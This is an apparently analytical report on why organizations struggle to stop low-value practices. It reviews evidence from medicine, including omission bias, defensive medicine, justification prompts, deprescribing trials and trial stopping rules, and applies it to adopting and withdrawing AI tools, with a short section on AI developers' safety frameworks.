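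People do show omission bias, but its strength varies. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* pools 21 samples and reports an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, close to the size of the sunk-cost effect. The true average could plausibly lie between 0.14 and 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions, so people may condemn a harmful action without being equally reluctant to take one.

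*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) explains the unevenness with norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to this theory, people react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows unusual behaviour, because they can easily imagine the usual behaviour leading to a better result. In a classic experiment, two investors lose the same amount, one after moving money to a new firm and the other after leaving it where it was. People expect the one who moved the money to feel more regret. But when the decision follows an earlier loss, observers expect the person to change something, and the effect shrinks or reverses.

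Goalkeepers may be an example from outside the laboratory. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks and calculated that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre of the goal, but they almost always jump left or right. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still, because jumping is the norm. The data cover only what goalkeepers did, not how they felt, so they don't test this explanation.

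A doctor whose patient expects a test or a prescription is in a similar position, since withholding it is the unusual choice. Norm theory also predicts that as a kind of AI tool goes from rare to common, the manager who refuses it will have more to explain than the one who buys it. A refusal based on the same evidence would then become harder to defend as adoption spreads.

Doctors don't always lean toward action, however. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care outside hospitals, describes a doctor who is unsure whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to a stroke patient with mild symptoms. The doctor may give more weight to a bleed the drug could cause than to the damage from leaving the clot alone. The review found only three articles on omission bias, one of which covered a single patient. Still, the example suggests a difference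 between treatments that can visibly injure someone within hours and routine tests, whose harm is slow and hard to trace.

### What doctors say they fear

Raudasoja, Tikkinen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on low-value care and barriers to de-implementation among primary care physicians*, surveyed doctors in Austria, Finland, Greece, Italy, Japan and Sweden about what stops them from reducing low-value care. Of the 1,220 who answered that part, 81% rated fear of medical error a barrier of moderate or major importance, and 79% gave that rating to fear of underdiagnosis or undertreatment. The highest share, 85%, gave it to patients' expectation that something will be done, and about as many gave it to workload as to fear of error.

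Only about one in ten of the doctors invited took part, and those who care about overuse were probably more likely to reply. "Medical error" could mean a harmful treatment as well as a missed diagnosis. The answers also don't show whether a doctor fears hurting a patient or being held responsible for it. Raudasoja and colleagues cite an American survey that addresses blame more directly, in which 85% of respondents named fear of malpractice claims as a reason for overtreatment.

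Among the doctors in the six countries, 85% considered overdiagnosis a problem in their country's health care, but only 52% saw it as one in their own practice. Warning such doctors about overuse in general may have little effect, because many will already see it as a problem.

### Do lawsuits change how doctors practise?

Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from legal claims. Even if doctors practise it, it may not protect them.

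Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues (2015), in *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims*, matched nearly all hospital admissions in Florida from 2000 to 2009 with the malpractice records of the doctors in charge. They ranked the doctors in each specialty by average hospital charges, adjusted for patients' characteristics and diagnoses, and checked for claims over incidents in the following year. Among internists, 1.5% of the lowest-spending fifth faced a claim, compared with 0.3% of the highest-spending fifth. The pattern was statistically significant in six of seven specialties and largely held when they compared each doctor's lower-spending and higher-spending years.

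If the spending caused the difference in claims, an internist who moved from the lowest-spending group to the highest would avoid about one claim in 83 years of practice. Charges per admission would nearly double, from about $20,000 to $39,000. That is a poor bargain for society unless the extra care also helps patients, but it costs the doctor almost nothing because insurers and patients pay.

Jena and colleagues had limited information on how sick the patients were. They expected this to hide the pattern more than create it, since doctors with sicker patients should both spend more and face more claims. They could not tell whether the extra care prevented mistakes or only made patients less inclined to sue, and the records don't show the doctors' motives.

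Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) came closer to testing motive. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent care at military facilities, but family members treated there can, and so can any patient the military health system sends to a civilian hospital. According to NBER's summary of an earlier version, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), they compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and used family members and retirees to account for other differences between the two settings. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients from a setting where they couldn't sue to one where they could.

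With either approach, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, which suggests that doctors worry most about missing a diagnosis. There was no sign in deaths or readmissions that these patients fared worse, though the evidence on outcomes is not conclusive. The patients were also healthier than average, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than to be paid for each service.

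The 5% measures only the effect of lawsuits. A military doctor who misses a diagnosis still has to face the patient's family, a superior and their own conscience, so fear of blame in general could account for more unnecessary care than that.

In childbirth, the effect was the opposite. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found suggestive evidence that doctors who were immune from lawsuits performed more caesareans, about 4% more according to MIT News. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about harm from their own actions may treat less.

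This fits poorly with the Florida data, in which 2.7% of the obstetricians with the highest caesarean rates faced a claim, compared with 5.7% of those with the lowest. If obstetricians performed caesareans mainly for legal protection, those immune from claims should have performed fewer. Perhaps the Florida obstetricians had other reasons for operating, or military practice differs. Other doctors report avoiding patients for defensive reasons. In a British survey that Jena and colleagues cite, 78% of hospital doctors said they practised defensive medicine, and 21% said they avoided high-risk procedures.

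Legal liability can therefore lead to more or less intervention, depending on which mistake a patient is more likely to notice and pursue. Making managers answer for AI failures would not necessarily make them cautious about AI. If they also expect blame for falling behind, they might buy the tool everyone else has bought.

### What happened when doctors had to give reasons

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, although the drugs don't help against these illnesses. In a trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues gave 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles some education about the guidelines, then randomly assigned the practices to receive none, one, two or all three of the following for 18 months:

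- **Suggested alternatives:** the ordering software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Written justification:** a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic was prompted to type a reason into the patient's record.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Additional fall compared with education only |
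|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, possibly chance |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing nearly halved in the practices that had only education, perhaps because of the lesson, a wider trend or the clinicians' knowledge that researchers were watching. The written justification therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point fall in the practices that used it.

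Before the trial, doctors had to explain themselves to a disappointed patient only when they refused an antibiotic. The justification box prompted them for a reason when they prescribed one, and colleagues might read that reason later. Peer comparison showed clinicians their own prescribing rate, which is useful because so many doctors think overuse happens elsewhere, and showed them that the best prescribers rarely gave in to patients.

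The effects faded when the interventions stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and from 4.8% to 6.3% in the peer comparison group, while it kept falling in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The follow-up analysis used slightly different figures for the end of the trial. Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. An organization that relies on written reasons should probably plan to ask for them indefinitely.

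In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on other kinds of overuse in 60 practices. Half the practices got education alone. In the other half, clinicians also saw alerts describing the harms of unnecessary care and their colleagues' behavior, for example that most rarely tested men over 75 for prostate cancer. Clinicians who ordered that test or an unexplained urine test anyway had to give a reason. If they left the box empty, the record showed "No justification given".

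After 18 months, the alerts had reduced prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 eligible patients a year and urine tests by 5.5, relative to education alone. The gap in prostate tests opened because testing rose in the practices with education alone, while the rate hardly changed in the practices with alerts. A small error in the randomization had left the two groups with different rates at the start, so some of the rise may have been a return to a more typical level.

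The urine tests fell in the practices with alerts, but clinicians could have improved their score by recording a symptom instead of skipping the test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate unnecessary testing from poor record-keeping. Asking for written reasons may improve both records and decisions, or only records.

The alerts barely reduced overtreatment of diabetes, which fell by 1.4 per 100 patients, and slightly more of the previously overtreated patients ended up with poorly controlled blood sugar. The result may have been weak partly because the diabetes alert didn't prompt clinicians for a justification, and partly because they had to reduce a treatment the patient was already taking, which is closer to withdrawing an AI system than to declining one.

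In these trials, guidelines had already established that the care was usually unnecessary, so it was fair to ask for reasons only from clinicians who went ahead. With a new AI tool, nobody may know yet whether it is a mistake to use it or to refuse it. If an organization requires reasons for only one of these choices, people will probably make that choice less often, whether or not it is right.

### Who has to justify a decision about AI?

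Some executives ask for reasons only from people who don't use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that teams asking for more people or resources must first show why AI could not do the work, and that AI use would count in performance reviews. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that year that he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, had not started using AI coding tools within a week.

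Both executives may have been right about the tools, and a mandate can help when only habit keeps people from using a tool. But a mandate also makes it harder to learn where a tool doesn't work. Employees who expect to be penalized for objecting may keep quiet or use the tool for show, like the frontline workers in Kawakami and colleagues' study who ran an algorithm only as a formality. Usage figures would then rise, and the executive could take this as a sign that the mandate was working. The antibiotic trial makes it plausible that these policies increase reported use, but it can't show by how much, or whether the work improves.

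The people who will answer for mistakes are often absent when an organization chooses a tool. *What AI hesitancy says about healthcare's real priorities* (Deutsch, 2026), an opinion article by the chief executive of a company called Bridge, cites a survey in which 65% of primary care physicians had little or no part in selecting the AI tools for their own practices. These doctors remain responsible for their patients but had little or no chance to refuse the tools. The article also mentions protests by nurses' unions that want hospitals to slow down. A union can raise an objection that would be risky for one nurse, though a public protest is poorly suited to reporting a fault in a particular product.

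Legal protection for individual objectors is patchy. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A social worker who thinks a transcription tool distorts what clients say would have to rely instead on more general employment and whistleblowing law.

Public agencies can also come under outside pressure to adopt AI. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told large federal agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to their use of AI. There is some pressure against adoption too, because the same memorandum requires safeguards for high-impact uses, and agencies that use AI have more to report than those that don't. But an agency can present a list of AI uses as progress, and it has no comparable way to get credit for carefully studying a proposal and turning it down.

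Outsiders tend to blame organizations for the AI they use. Journalists and incident databases record the harm a system causes, but rarely the time a council wasted because it never bought one. Inside an organization with an enthusiastic leader, the blame may fall mostly on people who hold back. A middle manager probably hears internal criticism every week and external criticism only after a scandal, which would help explain why some doubtful systems stay in use until a newspaper writes about them. This account fits the MyCity chatbot, but it's a guess about managers in general.

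### Liability for using medical AI, and for ignoring it

Since 2024, a US federal rule has barred health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through the clinical algorithms they use. It holds providers responsible for decisions they base on software someone else built. The rule was still in force in October 2026, although an executive order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that merely have unequal effects.

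*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such liability might change behaviour. In the model, a company designs an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, because improving it for them costs more. A doctor then decides whether to consult it. The doctor pays a penalty for following a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, unless the AI is equally accurate for everyone.

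This can keep a useful tool out of use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor working alone would choose the right treatment for 75 of 100 disadvantaged patients, and that following the AI would raise this to 80. The AI would still be wrong for 20 patients, and each of those errors would expose the doctor to the penalty. If the doctor minds one penalty half as much as one wrong treatment, the 20 penalties weigh as much as ten wrong treatments. That is more than the five wrong treatments the AI would prevent, so the doctor leaves it off. The model attaches no penalty to the 25 mistakes the doctor would make alone.

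As the penalty grows, the doctor at first uses the AI less for disadvantaged patients, then more again because the company responds by making the tool more accurate for them. Requiring equal accuracy from the start can harm both groups, since the company may meet the requirement largely by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the doctor knows how accurate the AI is. Luan and colleagues left out ordinary malpractice claims and did not measure what any doctor did.

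Doctors could face claims for ignoring AI as well. A patient whose doctor dismissed a correct warning has an obvious complaint, and the warning is on record. Malpractice law generally judges doctors by what competent colleagues would do, so the legal risk of not using a tool should grow as the tool becomes common. That would be a good reason to adopt a tool that works, but common practice can be a poor guide to whether a tool works, as it was with computer-aided detection.

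### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers of the most advanced AI also fear holding back, because a company that delays a model may lose ground to one that doesn't. Some have written this concern into their safety rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

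According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic moved away from that promise in stages, and in February 2026 it issued a substantially different version. It argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so pausing alone would leave it behind without making the world safer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

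In the revised policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to following its own recommendations for the whole industry. It has instead adopted some commitments that depend on what other relevant developers do, for situations in which it can be confident about their actions.

Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, the stricter rule applied until a rival behaved worse, so one careless release could loosen the rules elsewhere. Anthropic's stricter commitments apply only once rivals can be relied on, so each company could end up waiting for the others. Both approaches give the least protection when competition is most intense. The companies could reply that a developer that promised to stop alone would either break the promise under that pressure or let a less careful developer take the lead. There is little evidence for either side, since no leading developer has paused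 for long enough to show what its rivals would do.

Companies and hospitals that buy AI often argue, much as the developers do, that they can't hold back while others adopt it. The argument is weaker for buyers because the developers are worried about a catastrophe that could reach everyone regardless of which company caused it. A hospital that declines a bad billing tool avoids the errors and the cost even if every other hospital buys it. Competitors' choices matter to the hospital mainly if the tool gives them a real advantage, and the hospital can look for evidence of that before deciding.

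## Which ways of stopping have worked in medicine?

A hospital that has decided to stop a practice still has to get its staff to stop. Researchers have tested ways of doing this in more than two hundred randomized trials. The best-supported method is to teach clinicians about the practice and show them data on how often they use it, which cuts low-value care by roughly a quarter. Effects were larger in some smaller trials in which patients questioned a drug they were already taking. Hardly any of this research is about ending a practice outright.

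### Choosing Wisely

In 2012 the ABIM Foundation, the charitable arm of a US body that certifies doctors, launched Choosing Wisely, the best-known campaign against low-value care. According to Healthcare Value Hub's *Reducing Low-Value Care*, it asked each participating medical society to list at least five services that clinicians should discuss with patients. The ABIM Foundation's *Health Systems are using Choosing Wisely® Recommendations* reports that more than 80 medical organizations have since produced over 600 recommendations. The lists were advisory, so doctors could still order any service on them.

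Most doctors seem to have done so at first. Alan Rosenberg of the insurer Anthem and colleagues checked insurance claims for seven of the listed services. Syrop, in *Choosing Wisely Campaign Only Modestly Reduces Unnecessary Services*, reports that the use of two fell, while the other five stayed level or rose. The falls were small. Scans for simple headaches dropped from 14.9% to 13.4%, and heart imaging in people without heart disease dropped from 10.8% to 9.7%, according to The Hospitalist's *Have the Choosing Wisely campaign recommendations led to changes in practice?*

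Some hospitals did more than circulate the lists. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 articles and found that active measures produced the intended result 65% of the time, compared with 13% for the lists alone. Active measures with several components succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 47% for those with one.

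These percentages count successes of any size, and only 17% of the studies had a control group. Hospitals whose efforts failed may also have been less likely to publish them, which would make the active measures look more effective than they are. The ABIM Foundation supported the review, but the finding that its lists did little by themselves was against its interests.

The Evidence-Based Interventions programme of England's National Health Service, which began in 2019, publishes clinical criteria for when a procedure is appropriate. *De-implementation of healthcare interventions post-COVID-19* (Glynn, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 procedures from the second wave of guidance with similar procedures that the programme did not cover. By February 2022, hospitals were doing significantly fewer of six of them than the comparison predicted. The reductions were 57% for exercise heart tests,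 45% for adenoid removal and under 1% for one type of knee surgery. The other six were at or above the expected level, with endoscopies of the upper gut 12% above it.

The pandemic makes these results hard to interpret, because hospitals cancelled most planned care just as the guidance came out. Surgeons working through a backlog might have put low-value procedures last even without the criteria. The first wave, which covered 17 procedures, had little effect. Many were already declining, and the local bodies that pay for care often had their own restrictions.

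A professional body could publish a similar list of AI uses that its members should question, but judging by this record, the list alone would change little.

### What the randomized trials tested

Raudasoja, Falkenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research*, found 227 trials published between 1982 and 2021. Nearly half aimed to reduce antibiotic use, and 85% targeted doctors. The most common methods were printed or online teaching materials, group teaching sessions, and audit and feedback, in which someone measures what clinicians do and shows them the results. Two thirds of the trials combined several methods, so they can't show which methods worked.

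In 82% of the trials, researchers reported at least some of the effect they wanted, but the quality of the trials was often poor. Missing data put 60% of them at high risk of bias. Most trials randomized whole clinics or similar groups, and half of those had 24 groups or fewer, so chance could strongly affect their results. Only 28% measured low-value care itself. Most counted the total volume of a treatment, which can also fall because doctors withhold it from patients who need it.

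All but two of the trials aimed to reduce the use of a practice, and 42 of those also aimed to replace it. No trial aimed to abandon a practice.

A later review, *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025), found 140 trials in general practice and other primary care and combined the 69 that were similar enough. The table gives the main results, compared with doing nothing.

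| Method | Trials | Change in low-value care (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching clinicians | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Teaching clinicians, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Teaching patients | 4 | −16% (−51% to +21%) | Low |
| Teaching patients and clinicians | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
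| Teaching both, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

The 23% fall means about 7 fewer patients in every 100 received the unnecessary care. More intensive versions of the method worked better. But results varied so much between trials that a clinic adopting any of these methods could plausibly see no change.

The combinations look better than the single methods, although their ranges overlap. An older overview, *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions*, found eight reviews that directly compared the two approaches to changing clinicians' behaviour. Four favoured combinations, three had mixed results and one found combinations generally ineffective.

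The reductions seem to have been safe. None of the 14 trials that measured patients' health found that it got worse, and only one of 17 found a possible drop in appropriate care. It is harder to say whether the effort pays for itself. *Reporting of costs and economic impacts in randomized trials of de-implementation interventions* found that only 18 of the 227 earlier trials reported what the intervention cost.

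Both reviews left out trials that took patients off a drug. Raudasoja and colleagues reasoned that ending a treatment already in use, such as a long-term sedative, differs from not starting one, such as an antibiotic for a cold. Withdrawing an AI system differs from not deploying one in a similar way. Even for non-deployment the comparison is imperfect, because a doctor decides about antibiotics for each patient, whereas a firm usually approves an AI system once. The pooled results are a better guide to reducing how often staff use an AI tool for unsuitable tasks than to shutting the tool down.

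### Giving clinicians something else to do

Replacement means stopping one practice and starting another that serves the same purpose. *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions* (Norton and Chambers, 2020) distinguishes replacement from removing a practice entirely, reducing its use and restricting who receives it. In one of its examples, a doctor stops prescribing opioids as the first treatment for acute back pain and offers a stepped programme of other care instead.

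The reasoning for offering a substitute is that a clinician who is only told to stop a practice still has a patient to treat and no plan for doing so. *Changing behaviour, 'more or less'* (Patey, Grimshaw and Francis, 2021) compared interventions meant to increase a practice with those meant to reduce one, and found that the latter included substitute behaviours more often. This shows that designers expect substitutes to help, but not that substitutes work.

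Direct evidence on whether having an alternative helps doctors stop using a treatment is mixed. The Florida data showed that doctors moved quickly to newer stents when these arrived. In the antibiotic trial by Meeker and colleagues, however, suggesting other treatments was not clearly better than education alone.

Replacing a practice might do more to make a change last. Hospitals often keep infants with bronchiolitis on continuous pulse oximetry, a sensor that tracks blood oxygen, even when the infants no longer need extra oxygen. *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (2023) describes six hospitals that used education, audit and feedback to reduce this. Unnecessary monitoring fell from about half of the infants observed to about a fifth, then rose to more than a third after the hospitals stopped the programme.

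The same research group hypothesized that such gains fade because clinicians have no new routine to follow after the reminders end. In the protocol for a larger trial, *Sustainable deimplementation of continuous pulse oximetry monitoring in children hospitalized with bronchiolitis*, they call education and feedback "unlearning" and predict that the change will last better if hospitals also build a care pathway into the electronic record to provide that routine. The hypothesis fits the antibiotic trial, in which the effect of written justification faded once the prompts disappeared.

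The drawback of replacing a practice is that it assumes something must take its place. A hospital that swaps one unnecessary test for another doesn't help patients, and it never learns whether they would have been fine with neither.

With AI, replacement would mean moving staff from a failing system to a simpler tool or a better version. Hospitals did this when they installed Epic's second sepsis model, but nobody has compared that move with turning the alerts off.

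### Letting patients start the conversation

Deprescribing means reducing or stopping a patient's drug, usually under a clinician's supervision. It is the closest medical parallel to withdrawing an AI system, because the patient's daily routine has formed around the drug. Many older people take benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, for years to help with sleep or anxiety, although the drugs raise the risk of falls and confusion. A doctor who suggests stopping may meet resistance, and a busy doctor may just renew the prescription.

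The EMPOWER trial in Quebec approached patients instead. *An educational intervention to reduce the use of potentially inappropriate medications* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2013) describes the plan to recruit long-term users through pharmacies around Montreal and to randomize the pharmacies. One group of patients received a brochure about the risks of their drug, with a schedule for reducing the dose over 21 weeks. The other group received it after the trial. *Use of the EMPOWER brochure to deprescribe sedative-hypnotic drugs in older adults* (Martin and Tannenbaum, 2017) reports that 261 of the 303 participants, who were aged 65 to 95, completed the trial.

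Tannenbaum, Martin and colleagues reported in 2014 that 62% of the people who got the brochure raised the subject with a doctor or pharmacist. After six months, 27% of the brochure group had stopped the drug and another 11% had cut their dose. Only 5% of the others had stopped. About one additional person stopped for every four or five who got the brochure.

The gradual schedule matters because people who stop benzodiazepines suddenly can have severe withdrawal symptoms, including seizures. It also makes the first step small, because a patient can agree to take slightly less for two weeks without yet agreeing to give up the drug.

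The follow-up trial, D-PRESCRIBE, covered additional drugs and involved the prescribing doctor. *A consumer-targeted, pharmacist-led, educational intervention to reduce inappropriate medication use* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2015) describes how pharmacists gave patients a brochure and sent their doctors a written opinion. The results, published in 2018, covered 489 patients at 69 pharmacies. The table shows the share who had stopped their drug after six months.

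| Trial and drug | Brochure group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| EMPOWER, benzodiazepines | 27% | 5% |
| D-PRESCRIBE, sedatives | 43% | 9% |
| D-PRESCRIBE, glyburide (a diabetes drug) | 31% | 14% |
| D-PRESCRIBE, anti-inflammatory painkillers | 58% | 22% |
| D-PRESCRIBE, all drugs | 43% | 12% |

Only 56 people in D-PRESCRIBE were taking the painkillers, so the painkiller result is less certain. The higher rate for sedatives in the second trial may be due to the pharmacist's letter to the doctor, but the two trials recruited different people at different times. Of the patients who tried to taper off sedatives in D-PRESCRIBE, 38% reported withdrawal symptoms, though nobody reported a side effect that required a hospital stay.

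A much larger trial, D-PRESCRIBE-AD, tried to achieve the same thing by post. It enrolled nearly 13,000 people with dementia through two national US health plans (UMass Chan Medical School, 2024). The plans wrote about sedatives, antipsychotics and certain bladder drugs, either to the doctor alone or to the doctor, the patient and the caregiver. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, the trial's protocol, called this a "light touch". Neither set of letters reduced the use of these drugs compared with usual care.

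The results may differ because the Quebec patients had volunteered for a study and knew their pharmacist, while the American families received a letter from an insurer. Caregivers may also rely on a patient's antipsychotic to cope at home, in a way that people taking a sleeping pill themselves do not. There is therefore good evidence that patients can start the conversation when someone they trust is ready to continue it, but little evidence that a mass mailing is enough.

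Other research on involving patients is favourable but less rigorous. *Engaging patients in de-implementation interventions to reduce low-value clinical care* (Sypes, de Grood and colleagues, 2020) found that 19 of 22 studies reported a significant fall in the targeted practice.

The AI version would explain a system's risks plainly to the people it affects, give them a way to question its use, and then phase it out in steps. Some clinics already ask patients' permission before software records a visit, but nobody seems to have tested whether patients' refusals lead an organization to withdraw a tool.

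### What hospital staff say gets in the way

Patients cannot question a practice they don't know about. For *Understanding low-value care and associated de-implementation processes*, Parker, Kastner and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 people who had worked on Choosing Wisely projects in Canada, mostly in hospitals. In 12 of the 17 projects, the practice was something patients rarely ask for, such as duplicate blood tests or catheters left in too long. Staff blamed habit far more than patients' demands. In one hospital, most two-unit blood transfusions came from a standing order that doctors had entered at admission, so nobody decided on the second unit at the time of the transfusion.

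About a third of those interviewed discussed changes built into the ordering system, like the revised order sets at Christiana Care, and generally found that these lasted better than teaching. They also described two obstacles that teaching can't remove. Many hospitals could count how often they used a practice, but someone had to read through patients' charts to find out how often they used it wrongly. Hospitals also rarely had a target. "No one knows what proportions of patients actually need to be seen," one participant said, and some teams decided that any reduction was enough.

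Staff in intensive care gave more weight to evidence. In *Determinants of the de-implementation of low-value care*, Parsons Leigh, Sypes and colleagues (2022) collected 437 mentions of barriers to stopping such care from 172 articles. The most common, at 21%, was a lack of credible evidence that the practice was of low value. Clinicians' resistance to change accounted for 10% and patients' demands for 6%. They then interviewed 17 doctors, nurses and managers in Alberta, who mentioned 23 of the 29 distinct barriers.

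That agreement is weaker than it looks because the researchers coded the interviews with a list drawn from the articles, and more than half of the articles were editorials, reviews or other pieces without original data. One finding is still useful to anyone proposing to stop something. Writers described the chance to save money or move it elsewhere as a help, but "cost-cutting" as a hindrance, although the amount saved might be the same.

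*Development and usability testing of a multifaceted intervention* (Bérubé, Lapierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme to help Quebec trauma centres order fewer unnecessary scans and specialist consultations. The researchers listed obstacles such as fear of making a medical error, lack of time and poor access to data, then matched each one with a remedy. The programme includes performance reports from a provincial body, teaching materials, online visits and the involvement of the centre's chief executive. Eighteen people who run trauma care tested a draft and found 61 problems, eight of them critical. The study showed that hospital leaders could use the programme, and a later randomized trial was to test its effect on patients' care.

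These interviews record what staff believe, so they cannot show which remedy works. But the people who complained about having no targets were trying to stop something, and clinical trials solve the problem of absent targets before they begin.

### Stopping rules and independent monitors

A large clinical trial of a risky treatment usually has a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The doctors running the trial don't see the combined results until the end. The committee examines them at intervals and recommends whether to continue, using stopping rules that the trial's designers wrote before any patient enrolled.

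A stopping rule is necessary because repeated checks can mislead. Suppose a trial will enrol 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and its committee checks the results after each fifth of the patients. At the second check, 24 of 400 treated patients have died, compared with 40 of 400 in the other group. If the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% test. But a committee that applied this test at all five checks would wrongly declare an effect in about 14% of trials of a useless treatment, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to pass.

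In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution, which demands much stronger evidence early on and relaxes as the data accumulate. For five looks it works like this:

| Look | Share of patients included | Stop if chance would produce such a gap less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0005% of the time |
| 2 | 40% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.3% |
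| 5 | 100% | 4.1% |

The risk of a false alarm across all five looks stays at 5%. In the example, the 4% result is far above the 0.13% threshold for stopping, so the trial continues.

Committees often accept weaker evidence when a treatment appears to be doing harm, because doctors don't need firm proof that a treatment kills people before they stop giving it. Committees may also recommend stopping a trial for futility if the statistician calculates that its chance of showing a benefit, were it to run to the end, has fallen below a set level, such as 10%.

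In 1989 such a committee, the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, recommended stopping two of the trial's drugs, encainide and flecainide. Doctors were already widely giving drugs of this kind to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so a doctor judging by the heart tracing would have thought the treatment was working.

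Sponsors leave the review of interim results to outsiders for two reasons. A company that has spent years on a drug has a motive to dismiss a bad result as bad luck. Knowing the results can also damage the trial, even if everyone is honest, because doctors who hear that one group is doing better may steer their patients towards it. The sponsor normally makes the final decision, but if it rejected a warning of harm, it would have to defend that choice to regulators and ethics committees.

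Stopping a trial early can also establish a practice that hospitals later struggle to end. A trial that stops early for benefit is more likely than others to have overestimated the treatment's effect by chance. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues reported considerably larger effects in 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit than in 424 similar trials that had not. The Leuven trial of tight blood-sugar control, which persuaded many intensive care units to adopt the practice, stopped early for benefit. And a committee's authority covers only the trial, so doctors elsewhere can keep using the treatment until they hear of the result and act on it.

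Researchers applied such a rule to AI in the MASAI breast screening trial, where they carried out a planned safety check on the first 80,000 women before reporting the main results. They had decided beforehand that radiologists using the AI had to find more than 3 cancers per thousand women, and Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that the radiologists found 6.1. For an ordinary purchase, the equivalent would be to set a minimum result before the pilot and have someone outside the project check it, but published examples from outside clinical research are hard to find.

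## What has ended AI systems already in use?

In most of the withdrawals that researchers have documented, the government AI system ran until reporters, lawyers, campaigners or official reviewers exposed a fault. Governments have seldom withdrawn AI systems under stopping rules like those of clinical trials.

### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, searched for automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US had paused or cancelled. They counted any technical system meant to help or replace human decision-makers, so they included data matching as well as machine learning. During 2020 they asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They then studied 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people.

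In 31 of the 61 cases found, public bodies stopped a system after putting it into use. They stopped nine more after a pilot and three during development. In the other 18 cases, authorities banned or suspended a technology in advance. Many of these bans covered facial recognition, although some of the police forces concerned may already have tried it.

The researchers recorded every factor that influenced a decision, so one system can appear in several rows of this table.

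| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
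| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Supplier's decision to stop offering the system | 3 | 5% |

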